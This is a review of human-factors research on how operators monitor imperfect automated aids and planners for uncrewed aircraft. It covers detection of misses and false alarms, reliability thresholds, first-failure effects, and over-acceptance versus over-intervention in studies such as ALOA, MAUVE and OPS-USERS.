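An aid that fails in a fifth of cases is a poor model of automation that people would put in charge of aircraft, so Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tested a more reliable one in *Near-Perfect Automation*. Seventy-three people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

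Thirty-four per cent of participants caught the miss, and 67 per cent caught the false alarm. They therefore overlooked the miss about twice as often as the false alarm, similar to the ratio of 2.5 in the 2019 experiment.

Thirty-four per cent of 73 people is 25 people, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. For a proportion *p* estimated from *n* people, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.34 × 0.66/73) ≈ 0.055

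or about 5.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. Calculated by Wilson's method, which corrects for the fact that a proportion has to lie between zero and one, it runs from about 24 to 46 per cent. The same calculation for the false alarm gives about 56 to 77 per cent. The two intervals do not overlap, so the luck of who took part is unlikely to explain the difference.

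These intervals account for variation among participants but not among failures, because the experiment contained only one miss and one false alarm. Either may have been unusually easy or hard to see. Adding participants would give a more precise estimate of how often people catch that particular miss, but not of how often they catch misses in general. The agreement with the 2019 experiment, which had many errors of both kinds, is a better reason to believe that misses are harder to catch than false alarms.

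Participants who caught the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their eyes to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. This scanning could be a result of catching the failure as much as a cause, because the two minutes included the minute after the false alarm began, when anyone who had noticed something odd would naturally look around more.

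Trust ratings fell, appropriately, among participants who detected the failures, but rose among those who did not. To an operator who overlooks a miss, the automation appears to have kept working, so her trust grows when it should fall, and nothing in the task shows her the mistake.

As Moray and Inagaki's objection implies, the 66 per cent who overlooked the miss were not necessarily complacent, since they had three feeds to watch and almost no reason to expect an error. The experiment does show that a human monitor provides little protection against a rare miss, whatever the reason. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that designers should reconsider the operator's role, and suggested measuring the operator's state during the task so that the system can offer help when needed.

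### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

A false alarm shows the operator where the error is, while a miss, such as a tank without a box, does not. That alone could explain why participants in both naval experiments caught more false alarms than misses.

The distinction between reliance and compliance is also part of the explanation. Dixon and Wickens inferred from performance scores that the two kinds of error shift attention in different ways, but they did not measure where people looked. A companion experiment measured this, again with one simulated drone per participant, so its results apply to how people divide attention between tasks, not between aircraft.

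In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) asked 39 student pilots to fly a drone through nine mission legs. The pilots flew to set targets and reported on them, looked for small camouflaged targets on the way, and watched gauges that showed the health of the aircraft's systems. Ten system failures occurred, some while the pilot was only steering and others while the pilot was inspecting a target. Pilots who had not responded to a failure within 30 seconds saw a red flash and heard a loud alarm.

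One group had no aid. A second had an aid that sounded an alert at every failure and at no other time. The other two had aids that the researchers rated 60 per cent reliable, because each made four errors per ten failures. One of these made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

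| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while steering | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time while inspecting a target | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before looking at the gauges while inspecting a target | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
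| Share of time looking at the gauges while steering | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of time looking at the target image while steering | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found while steering | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid behaved as if they had stopped relying on it. While it was silent, they looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid did, and they looked at the target image less. They also found fewer camouflaged targets, although there were so few pilots that this difference could be due to chance. When the aid sounded, they looked at the gauges within four seconds, as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid.

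Pilots with the other faulty aid took 16 seconds to look. When they were busy, they detected only 42 per cent of failures, even though their aid announced nearly all of them. Pilots with no aid detected 92 per cent. Complacency can't explain the difference, because the pilots with the faulty aid were too slow to believe it. A low detection rate can come from distrust or from excessive trust, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

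Wickens and colleagues also estimated that these pilots studied the gauges for about seven seconds before accepting that an alert was genuine, by comparing the increase in response time with the increase in the delay before looking. The estimate is rough because, in the group without an aid, the average delay before looking was longer than the average response time, so the two averages must come from different sets of failures. The groups were also small, with about ten pilots each, and the difference between 42 and 58 per cent is statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test.

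The asymmetry between misses and false alarms can reverse when people know what to expect. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to judge whether the gauge's value had left a range that changed every 30 seconds. Each student did 80 trials after 20 practice trials, and half the trials contained a failure. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

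Again, some students had no aid, some had a perfect aid, and the rest had one of two faulty aids. The miss-prone aid announced only 8 of the 40 failures and never gave a false alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40, but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials with no failure. Students overlooked 5 per cent of the first aid's misses and accepted 35 per cent of the second aid's false alarms. They therefore caught misses far more often than false alarms, the opposite of both naval results.

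The students' expectations can explain the reversal. The miss-prone aid was silent in 72 trials, and 32 of them contained a failure. Anyone who knew this would treat silence as a reason to check, and these students in effect did the monitoring themselves. In the near-perfect experiment, one silence among many hid an error, and the participants had no warning of it. People therefore seem to catch misses well when misses are common and expected. Rare misses are harder to catch because operators see no sign of them and have no reason to look for one.

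Dixon and colleagues also found that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did overall. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone aid, and took about twice as long to respond. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to look at the gauge while it was silent, but even then they tracked worse than students with the perfect aid. This weakens the earlier conclusion that compliance and reliance are relatively independent. An operator may never notice a miss, but Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable, and often so annoying, that it lowers trust in the aid generally.

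### When an aid is worse than no aid

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments of this sort and estimated that people tend to do worse with an aid than without it when the aid is less than about 70 per cent reliable. Researchers still design experiments around this threshold. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which tested an aid for choosing between uncrewed vehicles, set the aid's reliability at 75 per cent partly to stay above it.

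The fullest check of the 70 per cent figure comes from the US aviation regulator, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure. By their count, sixteen studies met the criteria. Each had to compare people using an imperfect aid with people who had the same raw information but no aid, and participants had to know, from experience or from being told, that the aid made errors.

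Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from these studies. They scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

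This scoring throws away a lot of information. A large effect in a small experiment can miss significance and score 0, while a trivial one in a large experiment scores 1. Rein and colleagues instead used the effect size *d*, which is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. Some of the original studies lacked a proper comparison group or enough detail, so they dropped those and added three others, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

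*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65. The confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in *d*.

Even that threshold depends entirely on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. One was the drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens.

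In the individual comparisons, aids harmed performance only when people were doing several tasks at once. When the aided task was the only task, people always did better with the aid, even when it was 67 per cent reliable. In the drone experiment, aids that were about 64 per cent reliable worsened performance by between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations, and an aid that was 80 per cent reliable brought no improvement. Someone supervising several drones always has competing tasks, so an aid for that job may need to be considerably more than 70 per cent reliable before it helps. There are too few experiments to estimate how much more.

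It also matters how researchers calculate reliability. The standard formula counts every case in which the aid was right, including correct rejections, where it stayed silent because there was nothing to report:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + correct rejections + misses + false alarms)

If real events are rare, an aid can score very well by giving no alerts. One aid in the pooled data was 95 per cent reliable but found only 40 per cent of the events. The same predictions from the regulator's own software scored above 72 per cent when Rein and colleagues counted all its correct rejections, and below 39 per cent when they counted none.

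### The first failure

Operators tend to respond worse to the first failure of a previously dependable system than to later ones, which human-factors researchers call the "first-failure effect". An operator who has seen the automation work for hours does not expect it to fail, and notices late or not at all. Once she knows it can fail, she watches it more closely.

Most of the experiments above cannot test for this effect, because their participants already knew that the aid made errors. The pilots with faulty aids had been told which errors to expect. The inclusion rule for the pooled studies was meant to exclude people with badly mistaken expectations, so the 70 per cent figure does not measure how operators respond to a first failure either. An aid well above that threshold could still leave its operator unprepared for its first failure.

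The near-perfect experiment comes closest to testing the first-failure effect, and its low detection rate for the miss is consistent with that effect. Student pilots who knew about their aid's errors caught every failure when they were not busy, and Dixon's students, who expected misses, caught 95 per cent of them. But the tasks and displays were so different that expectation may explain only part of the gap. The near-perfect experiment also cannot show that detection improved from the first failure to the second, because one was a false alarm and the other a miss. A person who caught the false alarm and overlooked the miss may have found the false alarm easier to see, whichever came first.

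A proper test would give two groups the same task and the same failure, but expose only one group to an earlier failure of the same kind. It would also record whether participants in that group noticed the earlier failure, because the trust ratings show that a participant who overlooks the first failure becomes more trusting, and she then takes the second failure to be the first. The usual description of the effect assumes that the operator learns from a failure, but two-thirds of the participants in the near-perfect experiment did not notice the automation's miss.

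People may not stay alert for long even after they notice a failure. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments from Loft's group in which undergraduates classified ships with an aid. After each ship, the students saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it was 90 per cent for 40 ships, then 70, 50 or 30 per cent for the next 40, then 90 per cent again.

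The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never quite caught up. The aid's most recent performance also had a large effect on them. One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compared, called the delta rule, produces this kind of behaviour with a simple calculation. After each case, the person moves her estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

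new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. If an operator thinks an aid is 95 per cent reliable and her learning rate is 0.1, one error lowers her estimate to 85.5 per cent. Ten correct cases then bring it back to almost 95 per cent. If her vigilance follows her estimate, she will be no better prepared for a failure an hour later than she was for the first one. People who learn this way would show something like a first-failure effect whenever a failure followed a long enough run of success.

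The students in those experiments learned after every case whether the aid had been right, feedback that supervisors of drones usually lack. Someone who monitors an aid without feedback can update only on the errors she catches, so her estimate of the aid's reliability would drift upwards even if the aid never changed.

An aid can also get gradually worse without failing dramatically. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how large a decline has to be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of its decisions and pressed a button marked "Failure"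 if they thought it had become less reliable overall.

The researchers calculated how large a decline would have made half the participants press the button. After 100 trials, it was about 2.5 percentage points for people trained with the 75 per cent aid and 4.6 for those trained with the 90 per cent aid. This looks like good evidence that a more reliable aid makes people slower to notice trouble. Tan and colleagues suggest that users of the better aid had dismissed early errors as chance.

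Their fitted curves also allow a comparison with the trials in which nothing had changed. For a typical participant, they imply the following chances of pressing the button within 100 trials:

| Fall in reliability | Trained at 75% | Trained at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

People who had trained with the better aid were less likely to report a five-point fall in accuracy, but they were also much less likely to report a fall that had not happened. Their rate of correct reports was 46 percentage points higher than their rate of false ones, compared with 37 points in the other condition. So they could tell a worse aid from an unchanged one at least as well as the other group, and their higher threshold reflects greater reluctance to press the button. They did well partly because a fall from 90 to 85 per cent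 increases errors by half, from 10 to 15 in every 100 cases, while a fall from 75 to 70 per cent increases them by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

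## Accepting automated plans and recommendations

No warning light comes on when a proposed route or schedule is faulty. To judge the plan, the operator has to work out what a good one would look like and compare the two, which can take nearly as long as planning the mission herself.

Some faults are easy to test for. In the routing example with four aircraft, the operator only had to reject routes that passed through a threat ring or crossed another aircraft's route. This test identifies forbidden routes but doesn't measure how good the permitted ones are. Schedules are harder to check because eight targets can be divided among four aircraft in 4⁸ = 65,536 ways, even before choosing the order in which each aircraft visits its targets. No operator can compare them all, so she mostly checks whether the proposed schedule looks reasonable.

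A plan can also be the best available by the automated planner's measure and still be wrong. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, call planning algorithms "brittle" because they consider only the variables that their designers thought important. If a commander withdraws a target in a chat message, a planner that doesn't use chat messages will keep sending an aircraft there, so the operator has to recognize that the message affects the plan.

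An operator needs enough information and time to judge a plan. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. Military users found the detailed one too much work, but felt that the simpler graphical one left out details they needed to understand the problem. They also consider the 15 seconds that Patriot crews had to exercise a veto too short to sort out false radar tracks or to establish whether a target was a friend or an enemy. An operator who approves a bad plan in such conditions may have been unable to tell that it was bad.

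### Accepting too much and intervening too much

Over-acceptance means accepting wrong plans that the operator could have recognised as wrong. Measuring it requires both her chance of accepting a wrong plan and her chance of accepting a right one. If both are high and nearly equal, she approves most plans whether they are right or wrong. The opposite error is over-intervention, which means rejecting, changing or replacing plans that she should have left alone. An operator who does this is unlikely to accept wrong plans, but also unlikely to accept right ones.

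The table compares two imaginary operators. Each accepts right plans 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so by this measure they are equally good at telling the two apart.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong plans accepted | 60% | 25% |
| Errors in 100 plans if the planner is right 90% of the time | 6 wrong acceptances, 4.5 needless rejections | 2.5 wrong acceptances, 36 needless rejections |
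| Errors in 100 plans if the planner is right 50% of the time | 30 wrong acceptances, 2.5 needless rejections | 12.5 wrong acceptances, 20 needless rejections |

Operator A accepts too readily and operator B interferes too readily. With the poor planner, each makes 32.5 errors. With the good planner, operator B makes nearly four times as many errors as operator A, though she accepts fewer bad plans. If a study counted only wrong acceptances, she would appear to be the better supervisor in both cases.

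Which operator does more damage depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a planner is right with probability *r*. Accepting a wrong plan causes a loss *h*, rejecting a right one causes a loss *k*, and each check costs *c* in time taken from other work. An operator who checks catches a share *d* of the wrong plans and needlessly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. Compared with accepting every plan unseen, checking is worthwhile when

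(1 − *r*)*dh* > *rfk* + *c*

For operator B and the good planner, *r* is 0.9, *d* is 0.75 and *f* is 0.4, so the condition is 0.075*h* > 0.36*k* + *c*. Even if checking took no time, a wrong plan would have to be more than 4.8 times as harmful as a needless rejection for her checks to be worthwhile. If the two losses were equal, she would do better to accept every plan. Although this would look like extreme over-acceptance in the data, it would be reasonable reliance for an operator with her skills. But *h* may be hundreds of times larger than *k* when a wrong plan means firing a missile at the wrong target.

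### Checking and missing faulty routes in ALOA

In the Air Force Research Laboratory's experiments with its ALOA simulator, participants sometimes checked the automation too much and sometimes too little. Ruff and Calhoun summarise a series that began with a trial run of the simulator, in which participants supervised either one aircraft or three and planned routes at three levels of automation. More automation made them slower, because they knew or learned that the routing aid was imperfect and spent time verifying its routes.

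Those participants evidently did not accept routes blindly. They may have checked too much, since an aid is of little use if verifying its route takes longer than drawing one. Ruff and Calhoun blame the interface, which gave operators no efficient way to see why the aid had chosen a route.

The next experiment used ALOA's linked assignment and routing tasks. The experimenters set the automation of each task separately to low or high, and also varied the reliability of the routing aid. Participants finished both tasks faster when the two levels of automation were similar than when one was high and the other low. They also did better at analysing images, probably because automation elsewhere left them more time for it. They reported a fairly low workload, so the laboratory repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks.

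In the repeat, participants at the higher level of automation missed a routing error that followed a series of correct routes, which is the result most often connected with complacency. At the lower level, where they made more of the selections themselves, the aid's reliability affected their performance less. Ruff and Calhoun say only that the data "suggest" that participants became complacent, and they were right to be cautious. Their summary of the 2009–2011 papers gives no sample sizes or error rates for the routing experiments, so it doesn't show how many people missed the error or how many would have missed it without the earlier correct routes.

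Confusion about the automation is one of at least two other explanations for the missed error. The same experiment showed signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about which steps the computer is handling. If a participant thought she had already set a route's parameters herself, she would have had less reason to look at it again. Mode errors should be more common when the two tasks have different levels of automation, so an experimenter could check whether the missed error occurs mainly in those conditions. If it were just as common when both tasks were highly automated, complacency would be a more plausible explanation.

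The other explanation is that a participant who had just seen many correct routes had raised her estimate of the aid's reliability, as a learner following the delta rule would. She would then have checked less often, which was reasonable given what she had seen, even though the experimenter knew that an error was coming.

The finding about the lower level is also ambiguous. Ruff and Calhoun attribute it to engagement, which is plausible because a person who has chosen part of a route has already thought about what the route should be. But an aid that makes fewer choices can also do less harm when it is wrong, so its reliability would matter less even if participants were no more attentive. Experimenters could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same finished route, with the same fault, and varying only how much of the earlier work each group had done.

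In the laboratory's next version, the experimenters varied the reliability of both aids, and participants had to inspect each route on the map to decide whether it was appropriate. This came closer to testing their judgement than the previous version, in which they only confirmed each route's parameters and could do so without thinking about where the aircraft would go. The results again showed that automating one task affects performance on others, but Ruff and Calhoun report no further evidence of complacency from this version.

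A later study with 12 participants looked for personality differences. People who scored high on the "Emotion" scale routed aircraft more accurately at both levels of automation, but assigned tasks more accurately only when assignment was highly automated. The study compared scores on several questionnaires with performance on several tasks at two levels of automation. With 12 people, some of those comparisons would come out significant by chance, so it would be premature to choose operators on this basis.

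### Automatic firing and withdrawn targets

Cummings and Mitchell also compared levels of automation, but in MAUVE, where participants managed the timing of attacks by four aircraft. Three participants used each of the four schedule displays, which ranged from the plain table to the "super-active" version that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it. Each participant flew one mission with 7 unexpected events and another with 13. The events included new threats, new targets and changes to orders, and in the harder mission two or three often occurred within a minute.

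Commanders sometimes withdrew a target by chat message, and the researchers counted an error if an aircraft attacked it anyway. With the super-active version, the computer fired whenever the aircraft was armed, in place and within its time window, so the operator had to act on the message to stop the attack. With the other versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons herself.

The 12 participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the harder missions and one in the easier ones. Each participant had nominally three opportunities for this error in the harder missions and two in the easier ones, so the error rates were roughly 7 in 36 (19 per cent) and 1 in 24 (4 per cent). The true rates may have been higher, because operators whose aircraft never reached a withdrawn target could not wrongly attack it.

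Participants with the super-active version destroyed more wrong targets than those with the passive and active versions, apparently because they let the computer fire without comparing its actions with the latest orders. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants showed automation bias, and cited a 2004 paper by Cummings for earlier demonstrations of this bias in other time-critical military tasks.

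This is weak evidence because the differences between the four versions were not statistically significant and there were only eight errors in total. Participants with the manual version also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups did, even though they had no automatic firing to defer to. They had probably missed the chat message or forgotten it while they were busy. Participants with the super-active version could have made errors for the same reason.

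The super-active group had less to do, which supports the case for complacency. Its members also tended to give the best answers to chat-box questions about the current situation, although the difference did not reach the usual level of significance (*p* = 0.084). Overload is therefore a less convincing explanation for their errors than for the manual group's. The two groups may have made the same mistake for different reasons, but with only three people in each, it is hard to say more.

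A proper measure of over-acceptance would compare how often super-active participants vetoed attacks on withdrawn targets with how often they vetoed valid attacks. Cummings and Mitchell report only the wrong attacks that went ahead. A participant who vetoed everything whenever she was in doubt would have had a perfect score on this measure and missed most of her targets, though her overall performance score would have suffered.

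The overall score rose with correct attacks and completed damage assessments, and fell with wrong attacks, late returns and hits from enemy defences. The number of unexpected events clearly affected it. Automation had a marginal effect (*p* = 0.076), which came from the harder missions, where scores were worst with the "active" version.

### When following advice means intervening too much

The active version was meant to help by highlighting busy periods in the next 15 minutes and recommending that the operator move an attack. The operator could ask commanders for a later attack time. Cummings and colleagues report that participants with the active version made more of these requests than those with the passive version and performed significantly worse in the harder missions (*p* = 0.027).

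Each recommendation solved one conflict on one aircraft's schedule but could create another later. Participants kept asking for a particular delay until they got it, and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. They also treated all predicted conflicts as equally likely, although a conflict predicted within five minutes was likely to occur and one predicted 10 or 15 minutes ahead was much less certain.

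The rules for approving delays made this worse, because early requests were the most likely to succeed but also the least justified.

These participants kept altering the plan on the automation's recommendation, so their changes don't show that they distrusted it. They accepted too much advice and, by doing so, intervened too much in a schedule that was mostly adequate. Accepting and intervening are opposites only when the aid's proposal is also the plan in force. When an aid proposes changes to an existing plan, an operator who accepts an unnecessary change makes both errors at once.

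The published results give the number of requests, which establishes that the active version led to more interventions in the harder missions. They don't establish how much of the increase came from operators obeying the aid and how much from their own anxiety about the highlighted conflicts. Separating the two would require logs of which requests followed a recommendation and which of those recommendations were worth following.

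Overload also makes it harder to tell whether an operator has accepted a plan. Cummings and Mitchell describe two participants who could no longer keep up in the harder mission. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling at a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. An aircraft that the operator ignores continues with its existing plan, so in a log of decisions, ignoring it looks the same as accepting the plan. The first operator, however, had made a sensible choice about where to focus her attention.

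Two earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, also with up to four aircraft, tested management by consent, in which the system recommends an action and waits for the operator to approve it. According to Cummings and Mitchell, management by consent produced the best performance in the first experiment, but there was no difference in the second. The MAUVE result does not refute the favourable finding, because the active version was only one design, with a very conspicuous display and advice that covered only one conflict at a time.

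Cummings and colleagues then redesigned the display, replacing the shading with a dashed outline and adding a small diagram for each aircraft. Triangles on the diagram represented late arrivals and schedule conflicts. The height of a triangle showed how many targets were affected, and its position showed their priority. An operator could tick a target to see what would happen if commanders approved a delay. New problems appeared in yellow beside the existing ones in grey, so operators could see that a delay was a bad idea if it fixed a minor conflict but made the aircraft late for an important target.

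Fifteen people tried three displays: a timeline alone, a "local" diagram that showed how a delay would affect one aircraft, and a wider diagram that showed how it would affect all four. The local diagram produced the best scores (*p* = 0.004), while people with the wider one did no better than those with only a timeline. The wider diagram contained more of the information an ideal planner would want, but its users ticked and unticked targets about twice as often, apparently because they struggled to compare alternatives.

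The local diagram gave operators an easy way to compare a proposed change with making no change, which they had previously lacked. It reduced *c* and probably increased *d* in the earlier inequality. The diagram is a better remedy for over-acceptance than telling operators to be vigilant, and it also discourages needless changes.

In the second experiment, participants with better scores tended to request fewer delays (*r* = −0.550) and put more effort into correcting late arrivals (*r* = 0.553). These better operators were fixing the right problem, because a late arrival meant a missed target, while a conflict meant only a busy period that might lead to one. The correlation with delays is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.83 to −0.05 if each of the 15 participants counts once. It may also arise partly because falling behind led people to request more delays.

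A small number of requests is not always a good sign either. Participants with only a timeline asked for fewer delays in the harder missions than in the easier ones, probably because they didn't notice upcoming conflicts. They intervened less and did worse than those with the local diagram.

### How often the planner asks

An operator can also replan too often without rejecting any plans. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, using the OPS-USERS simulator. In it, one person directs several different vehicles to search an area, track targets and destroy hostile ones. The operator decides which tasks to approve. The vehicles then divide those tasks among themselves and can swap them without the operator's approval.

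When the planner finds a schedule that it rates above the current one, a button turns green and a sound plays. The operator can press the button to open a display that compares the two schedules, and then accept the new one, reject it or try to modify it. She can also press the button at other times. If she does nothing, the vehicles keep following the last plan she approved.

The experimenters limited the prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent prompts increased workload and worsened results. Some operators ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule, which added to their work and kept the vehicles from performing at their best. Clare, Maere and Cummings later reported that a third or more of operators ignored the set intervals, and that about 35 per cent of participants found the planner frustrating.

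The effect of the prompting rate is fairly well supported, because the experimenters set the rate. The effect of ignoring prompts is less certain, because operators decided for themselves whether to ignore them, and struggling with the task might cause someone both to ignore prompts and to perform badly. Participants with video game experience cooperated more with the planner and performed better, but they may have been more at ease with the simulator.

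"Consensus" in this research means replanning when the planner suggests it. An operator who replans whenever prompted but rejects every new schedule counts as in perfect consensus. The result therefore doesn't show that operators who agreed with the planner's plans did better, let alone that they accepted good plans and rejected bad ones.

In the 2012 experiment, Clare and colleagues let operators choose the interval between prompts. The 29 participants had all used the simulator before, and each flew three 15-minute missions. The prompts started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds apart, which would mean 30 prompts per mission at the shortest of these intervals and seven at the longest. Operators could use a dial to set the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

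| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed it (of 29) | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Average interval over the mission, mean | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Average interval over the mission, median | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Spread of actual replanning intervals (standard deviation) | 6.5 s | 9.5 s | 13.0 s |

The averages exclude ten missions in which the operator turned the prompts off at some point. The medians show that the starting value strongly influenced operators' choices, since a typical operator who started at 30 or 45 seconds stayed there. Keeping a setting that the experimenters had picked arbitrarily is also a kind of over-acceptance.

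People kept the setting near its starting value, but that value had no significant effect on how often they replanned on average. Those who started at 120 seconds generally replanned sooner than that, and Clare and colleagues suggest that they may have been bored. If so, some over-intervention comes from having too little to do rather than from distrust.

Once operators could adjust the prompts, workload no longer differed between the three conditions, but performance still did. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the interval between prompts started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. These differences are puzzling because the average replanning rate was also about the same, and the intervals operators chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. Extra prompts may have interrupted operators even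 when they ignored them.

The study's design may also partly explain the result. Each participant's three missions used different scenarios, which Clare and colleagues describe as similar in difficulty, but they do not say whether they rotated the scenarios across the starting intervals. If the 30-second start always used the same scenario, and that scenario was slightly harder, the difference in difficulty could produce the same result. The statistical test also treated the 87 missions as independent, although each person contributed three. I would give more weight to the 2010 results with fixed intervals, where faster prompting raised workload and lowered performance.

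### Changing how much operators trust the planner

If operators accept bad plans because they trust the planner too much, lowering their trust should help. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tested this in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* by influencing operators' opinions before they began. Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), reports the same test and details the method.

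After a tutorial on OPS-USERS, some participants read six real comments from earlier users who called the planner fast, intuitive and smart. Others read six from users who disagreed with its plans, thought it made poor decisions or wished they could assign tasks by hand. A control group read no comments. Earlier experiments had shown that the wording of information about an aid's accuracy can affect how much people rely on it, but those experiments mostly involved detecting signals, which is simpler than managing a team of vehicles.

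The comments changed participants' trust at the start and during the missions. People who often played computer and video games were more inclined to trust the planner too much. Among them, those who had read the negative comments achieved 10 per cent better system performance than those who had read the positive ones.

That figure compares the two groups that read comments. Without a comparison to gamers who read no comments, it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the negative comments helping and how much from the positive ones doing harm. A designer who wants to lower operators' trust needs to know this, because if the positive comments caused the whole gap, it would be enough to stop praising the planner.

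The 10 per cent figure also does not measure over-acceptance. The thesis mainly measured performance by the share of the search area that the vehicles covered. The planner was good but not optimal, and operators could improve on it by creating extra search tasks. An operator with less trust might cover more ground because she created more of these tasks, without becoming better at spotting a bad schedule. Clare had built a computer model of this process before running the experiment. In the model, an operator whose expectations exceed what she sees loses trust and intervenes more. This improves coverage until her workload becomes too high, with her interventions becoming less effective once she is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

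In the model, operators who trust the automation too much miss possible gains, and those who trust it too little become overloaded. A moderate loss of trust could therefore help one group of operators and hurt another, depending on how much trust each started with.

This may resolve an apparent contradiction about gamers. In 2010, they did better because they cooperated with the planner, which prompted operators at fixed and sometimes rapid rates. Operators who went their own way created extra work for themselves. In the later experiment, operators could gain by adding to what the planner did, and gamers did worse if they trusted it too much. An organisation that recruited or avoided gamers because of either result would be selecting on their readiness to go along with automation, a trait whose value depends on the planner.

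### Which experiments can tell the two errors apart

Few of these experiments can distinguish over-acceptance from over-intervention, because doing so requires researchers to know which plans were correct and to record what the operator did with both correct and incorrect ones.

| Experiment | Could researchers identify wrong acceptances? | Could researchers identify needless interventions? |
|---|---|---|
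| ALOA routing, with planted errors | Yes | Yes |
| MAUVE, automatic firing | Yes, as attacks on withdrawn targets | Yes, as vetoes of valid attacks |
| MAUVE, recommended delays | Only by working out whether each delay was worthwhile | Only by working out whether each delay was worthwhile |
| OPS-USERS, replanning prompts | No, because no plan was marked as right or wrong | No, though excessive replanning can be inferred from poor results |
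| OPS-USERS, trust | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

Only the ALOA routing experiments and the automatic-firing condition in MAUVE have designs that allow a direct comparison, and their published summaries don't give the two acceptance rates. The image and weapon tasks in ALOA also have known correct answers. In those tasks the operator checks a count or identifies tanks, which is much easier to score than a route or a schedule but provides less evidence about how operators judge plans.

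For OPS-USERS, Clare estimated how much of the area the planner would cover without help and how much operators' interventions added. This shows whether people improved on the planner overall, but an average gain could still include many harmful interventions offset by a few very useful ones. Researchers could save the state of the simulation each time an operator accepts or rejects a schedule, then run it forward many times with the old schedule and with the new one. The schedule that did better on average would be the right answer for that decision, and each operator's choices could then go into the same accept-or-reject table as those of someone counting diamonds. Researchers would need to exclude decisions where the two schedules came out nearly equal, because an operator who picks the slightly worse of two good plans has not been complacent.

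## What changes when the number of aircraft rises

An operator who takes on more aircraft usually has more events to handle, more displays to scan and more failures to catch, but these don't have to rise together. An operator supervising four aircraft on a shared map still has only one map to scan, and commanders may send the same number of chat messages whatever the size of the fleet. If all the aircraft use one route planner, a fault in it can send the whole fleet off course at once, which is easier to notice than one aircraft drifting off course.

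Suppose instead that each aircraft has its own automation, which fails twice in a session, and that each failure stays visible for one minute. The operator has time for one check a minute and divides her checks equally among the aircraft.

| | One aircraft | Four aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checks of the same aircraft | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Failures in the session | 2 | 8 |
| Expected share caught | 100% | 25% |
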